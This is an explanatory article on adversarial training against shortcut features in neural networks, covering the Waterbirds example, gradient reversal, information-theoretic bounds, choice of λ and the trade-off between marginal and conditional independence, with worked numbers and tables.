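# Adversarial training against shortcut features and its effect on out-of-distribution accuracy

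## Shortcuts, and how a test can reveal them

Adversarial training against shortcut features trains a neural network not to rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the cue from the first network's internal state, while the first network learns to make the adversary fail. This is meant to improve accuracy on data where the cue no longer accompanies the right answer. Judging whether it does requires some understanding of how an ordinary model comes to rely on the cue and which tests reveal that reliance.

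Take a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. In the training photographs 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset of this kind, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. With 1,000 training photographs, half of each bird type (a tidier split than the real dataset has), the counts come to:

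| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 475 (aligned) | 25 (conflicting) |
| Landbird | 25 (conflicting) | 475 (aligned) |

The bird type is the label, which the classifier should predict. The background is the attribute, a second labelled variable, and the one the adversary will try to predict. In 950 photographs the background agrees with the bird in the usual way; these are aligned examples, and the other 50 are conflicting examples. Background is a shortcut here, or spurious cue: it predicts the label in the training data but not, or not in the same way, where the model will be used. (Usage varies. In the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a shortcut arises only once a model relies on it.)

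A classifier whose output depends only on the background gets every aligned example right and every conflicting one wrong, so its accuracy equals the share of aligned examples in the test set. More generally, if a model gets a fraction *a* of aligned examples and a fraction *c* of conflicting ones right, and a share *p* of the test set is aligned, its accuracy is *p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*c*. The next table applies this formula to three imaginary models. The matched test has the same mix as the training data, the balanced test has no relation between cue and label, and the inverted test reverses the training correlation.

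| Model | Matched (95% aligned) | Balanced (50%) | Inverted (5%) | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Mostly background (100% on aligned, 60% on conflicting) | 98% | 80% | 62% | 60% |
| Bird only, right 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The bird-only model ranks last on the matched test, which is the wrong ranking for anyone who plans to use the classifier on birds in unfamiliar places.

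The last column is worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on whichever combination of label and attribute the model handles worst. It is a popular summary because it does not depend on how common each combination is in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds and measured 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% on the worst group. On celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and sex as the attribute, the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The 97.3% estimates accuracy on a matched test, even though the Waterbirds test photographs are balanced, because Sagawa and colleagues weighted the four groups by their shares in the training data before averaging.

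*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes the best-known case outside the laboratory, a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays. The detector did well on scans from the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, it could predict pneumonia fairly well from the hospital alone.

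### Why ordinary training picks up the cue

Ordinary training, usually called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training examples, where the loss measures how far the model's output is from the label. The attribute is not part of that average. In the bird example, the conflicting photographs make up 5% of the training set, and a model that uses the background already gets the other 95% right. Without any conflicting examples, the data cannot separate the two rules. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a language-model experiment of this kind with restaurant reviews. Every training review that mentions ambiance is positive, every one that doesn't is negative, and all 4,279 test reviews are counter-examples.

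When conflicting examples exist, a model could in principle learn the wanted feature, usually called the core feature. The common explanation for why it doesn't is that networks learn simple patterns first, and a stretch of blue is simpler than the shape of a bill. A theorem in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) supports this by showing that an idealised network learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature early in training. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) used synthetic data where they could set the complexity of both features. The network learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly tied to the label. But it did not always learn the two features in separate phases, and with an unlimited supply of fresh examples it eventually learned the core feature perfectly,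 even when the spurious feature agreed with the label 99% of the time.

The finite size of real training sets seems to matter a good deal. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a case in which the model doesn't need the cue. Each input is a list of 300 numbers. One equals the label exactly, another is ten times as large but agrees with the label in only 90% of training examples, and the other 298 are random noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 such examples reached 100% training accuracy. On test data where the large number agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40%, worse than guessing, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

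This happens because of which solution training favours among the many sets of weights that separate the training examples without error. Gradient descent on the standard loss tends towards the max-margin solution, which clears every example by a fixed margin with the smallest weights overall. Because the cue is a large number, a small weight on it is enough to classify the 900 or so aligned examples correctly. That leaves about 100 conflicting examples on the wrong side, which the model can correct by fitting the particular noise in each. Puli and colleagues proved that this combination needs smaller weights than any solution that relies more on the perfect feature, provided the cue is large enough, the conflicting examples are few enough and the noise has enough dimensions. The noise is different in new data, so fitting it doesn't help there. Accuracy was about 90% on aligned test examples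 and about 30% on conflicting ones. With these accuracies and *p* = 0.1, the formula above gives 36%.

Something similar probably happens with the birds. The smallest group in the real Waterbirds training set, waterbirds on land, has only 56 photographs, which a large network can memorise. Sagawa and colleagues' network had near-perfect training accuracy on every group, including the one on which it scored 60% in testing. So a low training loss on the conflicting examples is no evidence that the model has learned to recognise waterbirds.

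### What each kind of test can show

A matched test, also called an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test, reveals plain memorisation but not reliance on a cue. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where each shape always appeared in the same two corners. Shape, size and position all gave the right answer on matched pictures, so it became clear that the network had learned position only when they moved the shapes. The same problem affects the validation set, the held-out data developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately left the correlation in their validation data, as would happen in practice, and found that the scarcity of conflicting examples made the choice of settings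 unreliable. Many published results come from easier situations, such as Waterbirds, where the validation set is balanced as well as the test set.

All the other tests here are out-of-distribution tests, meaning that the test data differ systematically from the training data. A balanced test changes only the relation between cue and label. If accuracy is lower on the balanced test than on the matched test, and the pictures are otherwise of the same kind, the likely explanation is that the model relies on the cue. The overall balanced accuracy is less informative on its own, because a score of 75% could come from a model that is perfect on aligned examples and at chance on conflicting ones, or from a mediocre model that ignores the background. Measuring accuracy separately on each group distinguishes the two cases.

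An inverted test magnifies the effect, since nearly all its examples are conflicting. A score below chance is hard to explain except by reliance on the cue. In the medical experiments of *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), models trained the ordinary way scored below chance when an extreme planted correlation was flipped. Methods designed for changing conditions did better, but much worse than an ordinary model trained without the planted cue. Comparing against a model trained without the cue is useful wherever the experimenter controls the cue, because a method can beat a model that has failed completely and still perform poorly.

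Inverted tests can also mislead, because a model can do well on them by using the cue backwards. A classifier that answers "landbird" whenever it detects water scores 95% on the inverted bird test without using any features of the bird. Something similar has happened in visual question answering, where a system answers written questions about pictures. In the benchmark VQA-CP, the common training answers to a given type of question are rare in the test set, and the two distributions are roughly each other's inverse. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) documents how most published methods exploited this, by design or by accident. Researchers also tuned most of these methods on the test set, which favours settings that happen to invert the answers. A baseline that drew answers at random surpassed the best published results on some question types. Running a balanced test, or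 running the matched test on the same trained model, reveals the problem, since the backwards classifier scores only 50% on the balanced test and 5% on the matched one.

Testing on another dataset for the same task comes closer to real use, but it changes many things at once. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, cite a fall of 40–45% in accuracy when models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, are tested on ObjectNet, whose pictures show objects in people's homes from unusual angles. The background, the viewpoint and the rotation of the object all change. A better score on such a test is good news for anyone who wants to use the model, but neither a better score nor an unchanged one establishes whether the model still uses a particular cue.

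The remaining kind of test holds out a whole data source, such as a hospital or a style of drawing, after training on several others. Researchers call this problem domain generalisation, and they often report it alongside shortcut results as if the two were the same. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) distinguishes them because, in the standard unseen-source benchmarks, the features peculiar to a source do not correlate with the classes. A cartoon style, for example, does little to predict whether a drawing is of a dog or a horse, so there may be no shortcut to remove. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that Waterbirds, conversely, has a spurious correlation but no unseen source. The pneumonia detector faced both problems, because the hospital was the data source and also predicted the diagnosis.

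The choice of test can decide which method looks best. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published worst-group accuracies and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They then estimated how much of each benchmark's difficulty comes from the cue. They trained one model ordinarily and another with extra weight on rare groups, then calculated the log ratio of the probabilities the two models gave the correct labels in the worst test group. A high value means that discouraging the cue helps a lot. Waterbirds scored 1.32 and NICO++ −0.47. NICO++ is hard (worst-group accuracy averaged 37.8% across methods), but the cue doesn't seem to be the main reason, so a method built to remove cues can't help much there.

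### The adversary, and what its failure would mean

The adversarial remedy splits the model into an encoder, which turns the input into a list of numbers called the representation, and a task classifier, which predicts the label from that representation. A second classifier, the adversary, receives the same representation and predicts the attribute, here whether the background is water or land. The adversary is trained to predict the attribute more accurately, while the encoder is trained to keep the task classifier accurate and make the adversary less accurate, commonly through gradient reversal. If the adversary ends up doing no better than chance, it can't recover the background from the representation.

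"Adversarial training" more often means training on inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. This method does not use a second network to predict an attribute, and it can increase a model's reliance on shortcuts. Moayeri and colleagues found that image classifiers trained this way relied more on backgrounds than ordinary classifiers did. Their explanation is that an attacker can change an input only by a limited amount, and must spread that change across more features when the model uses more of them, including spurious ones. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found, in theory and on synthetic data, that one common type of alteration instead reduces reliance on spurious features when the spurious correlation is moderate or the core feature is easy to learn.

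The difficulty with the second network is that hiding a cue, not using it and being more accurate on out-of-distribution data are three different things. Qiu and colleagues found that their networks still encoded the cue after learning the core feature well. Retraining only the final layer on balanced data made such networks more robust, mainly by shrinking the weights on the cue, so the model used the cue less even though it was still in the representation.

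Ignoring a cue can also lower accuracy. In the first table of accuracies, the bird-only model scores eight points below the other model wherever the old correlation still holds, which may be most places, since waterbirds do live near water. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) describes a subtler loss in linear models with too few training examples to determine the weight of every core feature. The spurious feature is a weighted sum of the core features, so giving it some weight shifts the model's effective weights on all of them, including those the training examples leave undetermined. That shift can be towards the true values or away from them. If it is towards them, removing the spurious feature raises the error, even though the label depends only on the core features.

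## The adversarial objective, step by step

Write *z* for the vector that the encoder produces from a bird photograph. Let *T* be the task classifier's average loss and *V* the adversary's. Both are usually cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability assigned to the correct answer). The adversary's weights change so as to minimise *V*, while the weights of the encoder and the task classifier change so as to minimise

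*T* − λ*V*.

λ sets how much the task loss may rise to make the adversary perform worse, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. One side minimizes *V* and the other maximizes it, so the goal of training is a saddle point rather than the minimum of a single function. At a saddle point, neither side can do better by changing only its own weights. Training requires attribute labels, but using the finished model doesn't, because it consists of only the encoder and the task classifier.

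### From unlabelled domains to known cues

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced this set-up for a different problem, in which images from one source were labelled, images from another were not, and the attribute was the source. In one experiment, the labelled images were handwritten digits and the unlabelled ones were digits blended into patches of colour photographs. The method raised accuracy on the blended digits from 57.5% to 81.5%, compared with 98.9% for a network trained on blended digits with their labels. It failed when photographs of house numbers replaced the blended digits.

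*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) justifies the method with an earlier theorem. Apart from corrections for sample size, the theorem bounds the error on the new source by the sum of three terms: the error on the labelled source, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two sources apart, and the error of the best single classifier for both. The adversary is used to reduce the second term.

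In 2018 several groups replaced the image source with a known cue or a protected attribute. Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, tried to remove age information from a gender classifier, among other attribute pairs. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, took a similar approach to sex in income prediction, as did Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, to colour in digit recognition.

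This version needs no images from the place where the model will be used, but somebody has to know what the cue is and label it. The theorem about two sources no longer applies directly, because the training data contain no sample of the new conditions. Kim and colleagues argue instead that if *z* contains no information about colour, the task classifier can't learn to use colour, since *z* is all it receives. The objective has hardly changed since, and Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, still write it as the task loss minus λ times the adversary's loss.

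### One training step

With gradient reversal, a single step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of examples, each with a label and an attribute.
2. Compute *z* for each example, then both classifiers' predictions and the losses *T* and *V*.
3. Move the task classifier's weights in the direction that lowers *T*, and the adversary's weights in the direction that lowers *V*.
4. Compute how *T* and *V* would each change with *z*. Multiply the adversary's gradient by −λ and add it to the task gradient.
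5. Pass the sum back through the encoder and move the encoder's weights against it.

The gradient reversal layer carries out the multiplication in step 4. It sits between the encoder and the adversary, has no weights, and leaves *z* unchanged in the forward pass. Without it, the encoder would learn to make the attribute easier to predict, as in ordinary training on two tasks. The layer lets standard software run the procedure as if it were ordinary gradient descent. The two branches can use different images. Alvi and colleagues, for example, drew task labels and attribute labels from separate datasets.

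A small example shows how the two gradients compete. Suppose *z* is a single number, currently 1. The task classifier multiplies it by a weight of 1 and the adversary by a weight of 2, and each applies the logistic function to the product to get a probability. The correct label is 1 for both. For either classifier, the gradient of its loss with respect to *z* is *w*(*q* − 1), where *w* is its weight and *q* is the probability it assigns to the correct label.

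- Task classifier: *q* = 0.731, so the gradient is 1 × (0.731 − 1) = −0.269.
- Adversary: *q* = 0.881, so the gradient is 2 × (0.881 − 1) = −0.238 before reversal.

After reversal the total is −0.269 + 0.238λ. At λ = 1 this is negative, so *z* rises, which helps the task classifier but also makes the adversary more confident. *z* falls only when λ exceeds 0.269/0.238, or about 1.13. At λ = 2 the total is +0.208, and a learning rate of 0.1 lowers *z* to 0.979. The adversary's own weight grows from 2 to 2.012 in the same step, so its probability for the correct attribute only falls from 0.881 to 0.878. Because the representation here is a single number, any change to it that raises the adversary's loss also raises the task classifier's loss. A real representation has hundreds of dimensions, and the encoder can shrink the ones that carry the background while keeping those that carry the bird.

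### Why a perfect adversary measures information

The entropy *H*(*A*) is the average uncertainty about the attribute before anyone looks at the representation. It is 1 bit for a background that is water half the time. The conditional entropy *H*(*A*|*Z*) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known, and the difference between them is the mutual information:

*I*(*Z*;*A*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*Z*).

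Now let *p* be the true probabilities of the attribute given the representation, and *q* the adversary's predictions. The adversary's cross-entropy splits into two parts:

*V* = *H*(*A*|*Z*) + average KL divergence of *q* from *p*.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. So the lowest loss any adversary can reach is *H*(*A*|*Z*), a fact that Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, and Zhang and colleagues both use. Putting this lowest loss into the encoder's objective gives

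*T* − λ*H*(*A*|*Z*) = *T* + λ*I*(*Z*;*A*) − λ*H*(*A*).

The data fix the last term, so against a perfect adversary the encoder minimises the task loss plus λ times the information the representation carries about the attribute. A theorem in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) shows that a large *H*(*A*|*Z*) limits every possible adversary, including ones nobody has trained yet, because their error rate must be at least on the order of *H*/log(1/*H*), where *H* stands for *H*(*A*|*Z*).

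In the bird data, this penalty also penalises information that the task needs. A representation that recorded only the bird type would let an adversary predict the background with 95% accuracy. *H*(*A*|*Z*) would be 0.29 bits, so the representation would carry 0.71 of the 1 bit of information about the background. Some versions therefore penalise only the information about the background that the label doesn't already provide.

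### When the adversary is weak or late

The encoder can raise *V* by hiding the attribute, which increases *H*(*A*|*Z*), but it can also do so without hiding the attribute, by making the adversary's predictions worse than they need to be, which increases the KL divergence. Moyer and colleagues also note that an imperfect adversary gives no upper bound on the information *Z* contains about *A*. *H*(*A*) − *V* is a lower bound, so reducing it does not guarantee that the information decreases.

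An adversary can fail because it is too simple. Zhang and colleagues show that an adversary limited to linear least-squares regression removes only linear relationships. When it predicts the attribute from a single number *z*, its lowest mean squared error is the attribute's variance times (1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between *z* and the attribute. Training against this adversary therefore penalizes correlation, which is convenient for continuous attributes such as age. But suppose *z* is 0 for every land background and either −1 or +1, equally often, for water. The correlation is zero, yet the absolute value of *z* still identifies the background. The theory of Ganin and colleagues requires an adversary that can represent every function the task classifier can.

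The adversary can also fall behind the encoder. Suppose water gives *z* = 1 and land gives *z* = −1, and the adversary has correctly learned a weight of 2. Its loss is 0.127 (in natural-log units). If the encoder now swaps the two signs, the loss jumps to 2.127 and the adversary is wrong about every photograph, even though the representation carries as much information as before and a new classifier would quickly recover the background. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of only 0.693, so a loss above that level shows that the adversary is out of date.

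The obvious remedy is to train the adversary more. Alvi and colleagues' algorithm trains it to its best performance before every encoder step, and Moyer and colleagues suggest that over-training adversaries might improve results. However, an adversary that predicts almost perfectly produces almost no gradient to reverse.

### Other targets for the encoder

In the next table, the adversary's weight is fixed at 2, the correct attribute is fixed at 1, and *z* varies. The last three columns give the gradient on *z* from three possible encoder losses, before multiplying by λ. Positive values push *z* down.

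| *z* | Probability of correct attribute | Reversed gradient | Swapped label | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.993 | 0.013 | 1.987 | 0.987 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.238 | 1.762 | 0.762 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.119 | 1.762 | 0.238 | −0.762 |

The reversed gradient is weakest in the first row, where the attribute is most exposed. The survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) mentions this vanishing gradient as a weakness of the true minimax objective. Ganin and Lempitsky describe an alternative in which the encoder minimises the adversary's loss on swapped attribute labels. This gives a strong gradient early on, but they saw no significant improvement.

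Both of these losses keep pushing *z* down past zero, where the adversary's prediction is uninformative, towards a confidently wrong prediction. That prediction is as informative as a confidently right one, because anyone can reverse it. With a uniform target, the encoder minimises the distance between the adversary's prediction and a uniform distribution over the possible attributes, so the push stops at zero and reverses below it. Alvi and colleagues chose this loss over gradient reversal because it aims for an equally uninformative classifier.

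With more than two attribute values, the adversary's loss can fail to reflect information in its prediction, even without a reversal. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, compare the predictions (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) when the first class is correct. Both give the same loss, but the first still shows that the second class is unlikely. They therefore train the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's prediction. This also means that the encoder's part of the step needs no attribute labels.

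A uniform target is right only if the attribute values are equally common or the training procedure weights them as though they were, as Alvi and colleagues did. It also does not compensate for a weak adversary. If the adversary uses only one dimension of *z*, the encoder can make the adversary's predictions uniform by moving the attribute information to another dimension.

Kim and colleagues compared several losses on photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set every dog was bright and every cat dark, and in the other it was the reverse. Training on one and testing on the other gives an inverted test:

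| Encoder loss | Trained on bright dogs | Trained on dark dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.0% | 66.5% |
| Gradient reversal | 83.6% | 78.1% |
| Uniform target | 85.3% | 78.1% |
| Uniform target and reversal | 89.4% | 86.1% |
| Entropy term and reversal | 90.3% | 87.3% |

The choice between reversal and a uniform target seems to matter less here than using both. The benefit also varies between implementations. Alvi and colleagues trained a gender classifier on faces of only young women and older men, and their method raised its accuracy on a balanced test from 70% to 86%. When Kim and colleagues reimplemented the method on a similar split of the same face collection, accuracy on the inverted set rose only from 59.9% to 63.7%.

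### An adversary that sees only the output

Zhang and colleagues attach the adversary to the model's predicted probability instead of to an internal vector. This makes the adversary's task much simpler, since its input for a yes-or-no task is a single number. They also change the encoder's update by subtracting the part of the task gradient that would help the adversary before adding the term that hurts it. In the example with *z* = 1, the two gradients point the same way, so the subtraction would remove the whole task gradient and *z* would fall for any λ above zero.

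A model trained the ordinary way on census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 had a false positive rate of 2.5% for women and 9.2% for men. Training against an adversary that also saw the true label changed the rates to 6.5% and 7.0%. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

Their synthetic example is more revealing about shortcuts. The inputs are the protected attribute *r*, which is 0 or 1, and a noisy measurement *u* that tends to be higher when *r* is 1. An ordinary model gives each a weight of about 0.7. After adversarial training, the weights are about 0.6 on *u* and −0.6 on *r*. The model still uses *r*, but it subtracts it from *u*, so the output no longer reveals *r*. An adversary that receives only the output also doesn't directly limit what the representation contains, so a new task classifier trained on that representation could use the cue again.

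### Replacing the adversary with a formula

Some methods avoid the competition by computing the dependence between representation and attribute directly. Distance correlation uses two tables, one of the distances between every pair of representations in a batch and one of the distances between every pair of attribute values. It centres both tables so that their rows and columns average zero, multiplies them entry by entry, and averages the products. The result is large when examples that are far apart in one table tend to be far apart in the other. After scaling, it lies between 0 and 1, and with unlimited data it is zero only if the representation and attribute are fully independent. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) works in much the same way but replaces the distances with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two examples are.

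Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) also uses a kernel, but it compares two distributions, such as the representations of photographs with water backgrounds and those with land backgrounds. It takes the average similarity within each group and subtracts the average similarity between groups. If the two distributions are identical, the representation is independent of the background.

Müller and Berens split the representation into one part for the disease and one for the confounder, then penalise dependence between the parts. Distance correlation suits this purpose, but MMD doesn't, at least in the form they give, because it only compares the distributions of the two parts. If the second part were an exact copy of the first, their distributions would match even though the parts were completely dependent.

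Mutual information is harder to compute, and the usual neural estimator trains a second network to maximize a lower bound on it. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020) uses this estimator to avoid adversarial training. But a poorly trained estimator understates the mutual information, just as a poor adversary does.

Moyer and colleagues derive an upper bound instead. They limit how much the representation can record about the input, and train a decoder to reconstruct the input from the representation and the attribute together. Since the decoder already receives the attribute, storing it in the representation wastes capacity. On census data, a classifier recovered sex from their representation with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 88.8% from an adversarially trained one. Always predicting the more common sex gives 67.5%. Accuracy on the main task was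 also slightly higher with their method, at 84.2% compared with 83.1%.

### Stability and the choice of λ

Early in training the adversary knows little and its gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raise λ gradually, using

λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10*p*)) − 1,

where *p* is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway point. They didn't tune the schedule. Ganin and colleagues specify that it applies only to the encoder, so that the adversary learns at full speed from the beginning. Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, wait for a set number of iterations before raising the reversal weight in a straight line, though the delay helped on only one of their two benchmarks.

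A warm-up doesn't guarantee that training converges. Suppose the encoder gives *z* = *s* for water and *z* = −*s* for land, and the adversary has weight *w*. Near *s* = *w* = 0, the adversary's loss is approximately log 2 − *ws*/2. If we ignore the task and set λ = 1, a step of size μ changes *w* by μ*s*/2 and *s* by −μ*w*/2. Each step therefore multiplies *s*² + *w*² by 1 + μ²/4, so the pair spirals slowly away from the solution at *s* = *w* = 0. The sign of *s* keeps flipping, and after each flip the adversary misclassifies the background for a while, even though *z* still encodes it. Roy and Boddeti cite more general results showing that simultaneous gradient descent can fail to converge in such games without extra regularisation. Zhang and colleagues call the method "hard to get right and often touchy", and found that poor settings quickly made training diverge.

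The final λ is also hard to choose, because models that rely on the cue score better on matched validation data, so selecting by validation score favours a λ close to zero. Grand and Belinkov faced this problem and, following earlier work, chose their settings on the test set, which biases the resulting scores upward.

Ganin and Lempitsky suggest looking for low task error and high adversary error. This needs no labels from the new source, but a high adversary error could just mean that the adversary is undertrained. Ganin and colleagues use reverse validation in some experiments. They train a model on the labelled source, use it to label examples from the new source, train a second model on those examples, and test the second model on held-out examples from the original source. If the first model labelled the new source badly, the second model should do badly too. The procedure requires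 unlabelled examples from the new source, which developers who worry about a shortcut often don't have.

Orgad and Belinkov (2022) use a simpler rule for *BLIND*, which gives less weight to examples with an easily predicted attribute rather than reversing gradients. They choose the strongest setting that keeps at least 95% of the best task accuracy. The threshold is arbitrary, and it would fail on the three imaginary bird classifiers described earlier. The best of them scores 98% on the matched test, so the cut-off would be 93.1%, which rules out the bird-only model at 90%.

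Developers who have attribute labels for training can usually keep some for validation. They can then estimate accuracy on a balanced test, without new data, by measuring accuracy in each group and averaging the results. The scarcity of conflicting examples again makes this estimate imprecise. Of 1,000 validation photographs with the training mix, only 50 would be conflicting examples. A measured accuracy of 60% on those 50 would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is often more than the difference in accuracy between two reasonable values of λ.

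## Independence from the cue, or independence given the label

If the adversary is perfect and λ is large, the encoder learns a representation that carries no information about the background. This condition, called marginal independence, is wrong for the bird data. The bird type alone predicts the background with 95% accuracy, so a classifier that ignores the background receives a similar penalty to one that relies on it.

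The alternative is conditional independence, where the representation carries no information about the background beyond what the bird type gives. Waterbird representations should have the same distribution whether the background is water or land, and so should landbird representations. The perfect classifier satisfies this condition. Fairness researchers apply the same two conditions to a model's output, calling marginal independence demographic parity and conditional independence separation or equalised odds.

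### What marginal independence costs

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on the errors of any classifier whose output is marginally independent of an attribute. Suppose the attribute is the background, and the classifier labels a share *q* of the photographs with each background "waterbird". Waterbirds make up 95% of the photographs with water, so its error rate there is at least |0.95 − *q*|. They make up 5% of the photographs with land, so its error rate there is at least |*q* − 0.05|. The two error rates sum to at least 0.9 for any *q*. Half the photographs have each background, so the average error is at least 45%, and training accuracy is at most 55%.

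A classifier can reach 55% if it has access to both the bird and the background. With *q* = 0.5, its answers on the 1,000 training photographs would be:

| | Answer "waterbird" | Answer "landbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water (475) | 250 | 225 |
| Landbird on water (25) | 0 | 25 |
| Waterbird on land (25) | 25 | 0 |
| Landbird on land (475) | 225 | 250 |

The classifier answers "waterbird" 250 times on each background, as marginal independence requires, and 550 of its answers are correct. It gets every conflicting photograph right but only 53% of the aligned ones. It is using the background in reverse, because water now makes it less likely to answer "waterbird" for the same bird.

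With *a* and *c* again standing for accuracy on aligned and conflicting examples, marginal independence in this training set amounts to

0.95(2*a* − 1) = 0.05(2*c* − 1).

A model that ignores the background has *a* = *c*, so under the equation both must be 50%. A model that satisfies the equation can therefore beat chance only by doing better on conflicting photographs than on aligned ones. The best case is *c* = 100% and *a* = 52.6%, which gives the last row below.

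| Model | Matched (95% aligned) | Balanced (50%) | Inverted (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only, always right | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bird only, right 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Best under marginal independence | 55% | 76% | 98% |

An inverted test would rank the overcorrected classifier above the bird-only model that is right 90% of the time. Marginal penalties thus favour using a cue backwards, which inverted tests fail to catch. Adversarial training can produce this kind of reversal, as in the synthetic example from Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell described earlier, where the model gave the protected attribute a negative weight.

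Training rarely reaches exact independence, so the bound is weaker in practice. If the shares of "waterbird" answers for the two backgrounds can differ by δ, the same argument shows that the error rates on the two backgrounds sum to at least 0.9 − δ. A difference of 0.5 would allow 80% training accuracy. Zhao and Gordon prove related bounds for representations that are only approximately independent, and a similar bound applies when the attribute is the data source and the sources have different shares of each label. Under exact independence, at least one group must have an error rate of half the gap in label shares or more, here 45%, and *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) gives this as a reason to equalise error rates instead.

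The conflict is worst when cue and label always coincide. An output independent of the cue is then also independent of the label, so training accuracy can't exceed 50% with two balanced classes. Cue and label coincided in this way in Kim and colleagues' cats and dogs data, discussed in the earlier comparison of encoder losses. Full independence would have reduced their classifier to chance, so the gains must have come from a penalty that only partly removed the output's dependence on the cue.

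### Giving the adversary the label

A simple way to target conditional independence is to give the adversary the true label as an extra input. Its lowest possible loss is then *H*(*A*|*Z*,*Y*), where *Y* is the label, and the encoder's penalty becomes λ times

*I*(*Z*;*A*|*Y*) = *H*(*A*|*Y*) − *H*(*A*|*Z*,*Y*).

A representation that records only the bird type has no penalty, because the adversary already knows the type.

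Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, prove that this condition makes performance insensitive to the correlation between cue and label. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies in the four groups. Moving waterbirds from water to land changes only the relative weights of the two waterbird groups, so the average does not change if accuracy is the same in both. The model therefore scores the same on matched, balanced and inverted tests. The proof assumes that each bird type keeps its overall share and that a given bird on a given background looks the same in training and in use. The condition guarantees a constant score, but not necessarily a high one. A classifier that always answers "landbird" also satisfies it, so the task loss is needed to select an accurate model among those that do.

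Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, argue for independence given the label, using a model of how image datasets become biased. A signal *S*, such as an animal's shape, determines the label *L*. The image mixes *S* with a second variable *B*, such as fur colour. In the training data *S* also influences *B*, because people choose the images for the animals in them and tolerate an imbalance in fur colour. Once the classifier is deployed, *S* and *B* are unrelated. In one of their examples, a car camera estimates the risk of aquaplaning. Driving on a flooded road is dangerous, so all the flooded examples come from one test facility, and the background predicts the label.

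Their theorem covers the case where every relation is linear. Let *B* = α*S* + *N*, where *N* is independent of *S*, and let *L* = ζ*S*. The optimal classifier recovers the signal *S* and outputs ζ*S*. Its covariance with *B* is ζα·Var(*S*), which is zero only if the data are unbiased, the signal never varies or the label doesn't depend on the signal. Given *L*, however, the output is constant, so its partial covariance with *B* is zero. This would be true under any causal model for a classifier that reproduces the label exactly. The causal model matters more for the imperfect classifiers that training produces.

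They tested the idea on tiny images of a cross or a square, coloured green or violet. Every training cross was green and every training square violet, while in the test images shape and colour were unrelated. The results are averages over 100 runs:

| Training method | Shape is the label | Colour is the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| Four existing methods | 73.6–77.1% | 75.0–83.7% |
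| Three conditional penalties | 84.0–85.4% | 86.7–87.1% |

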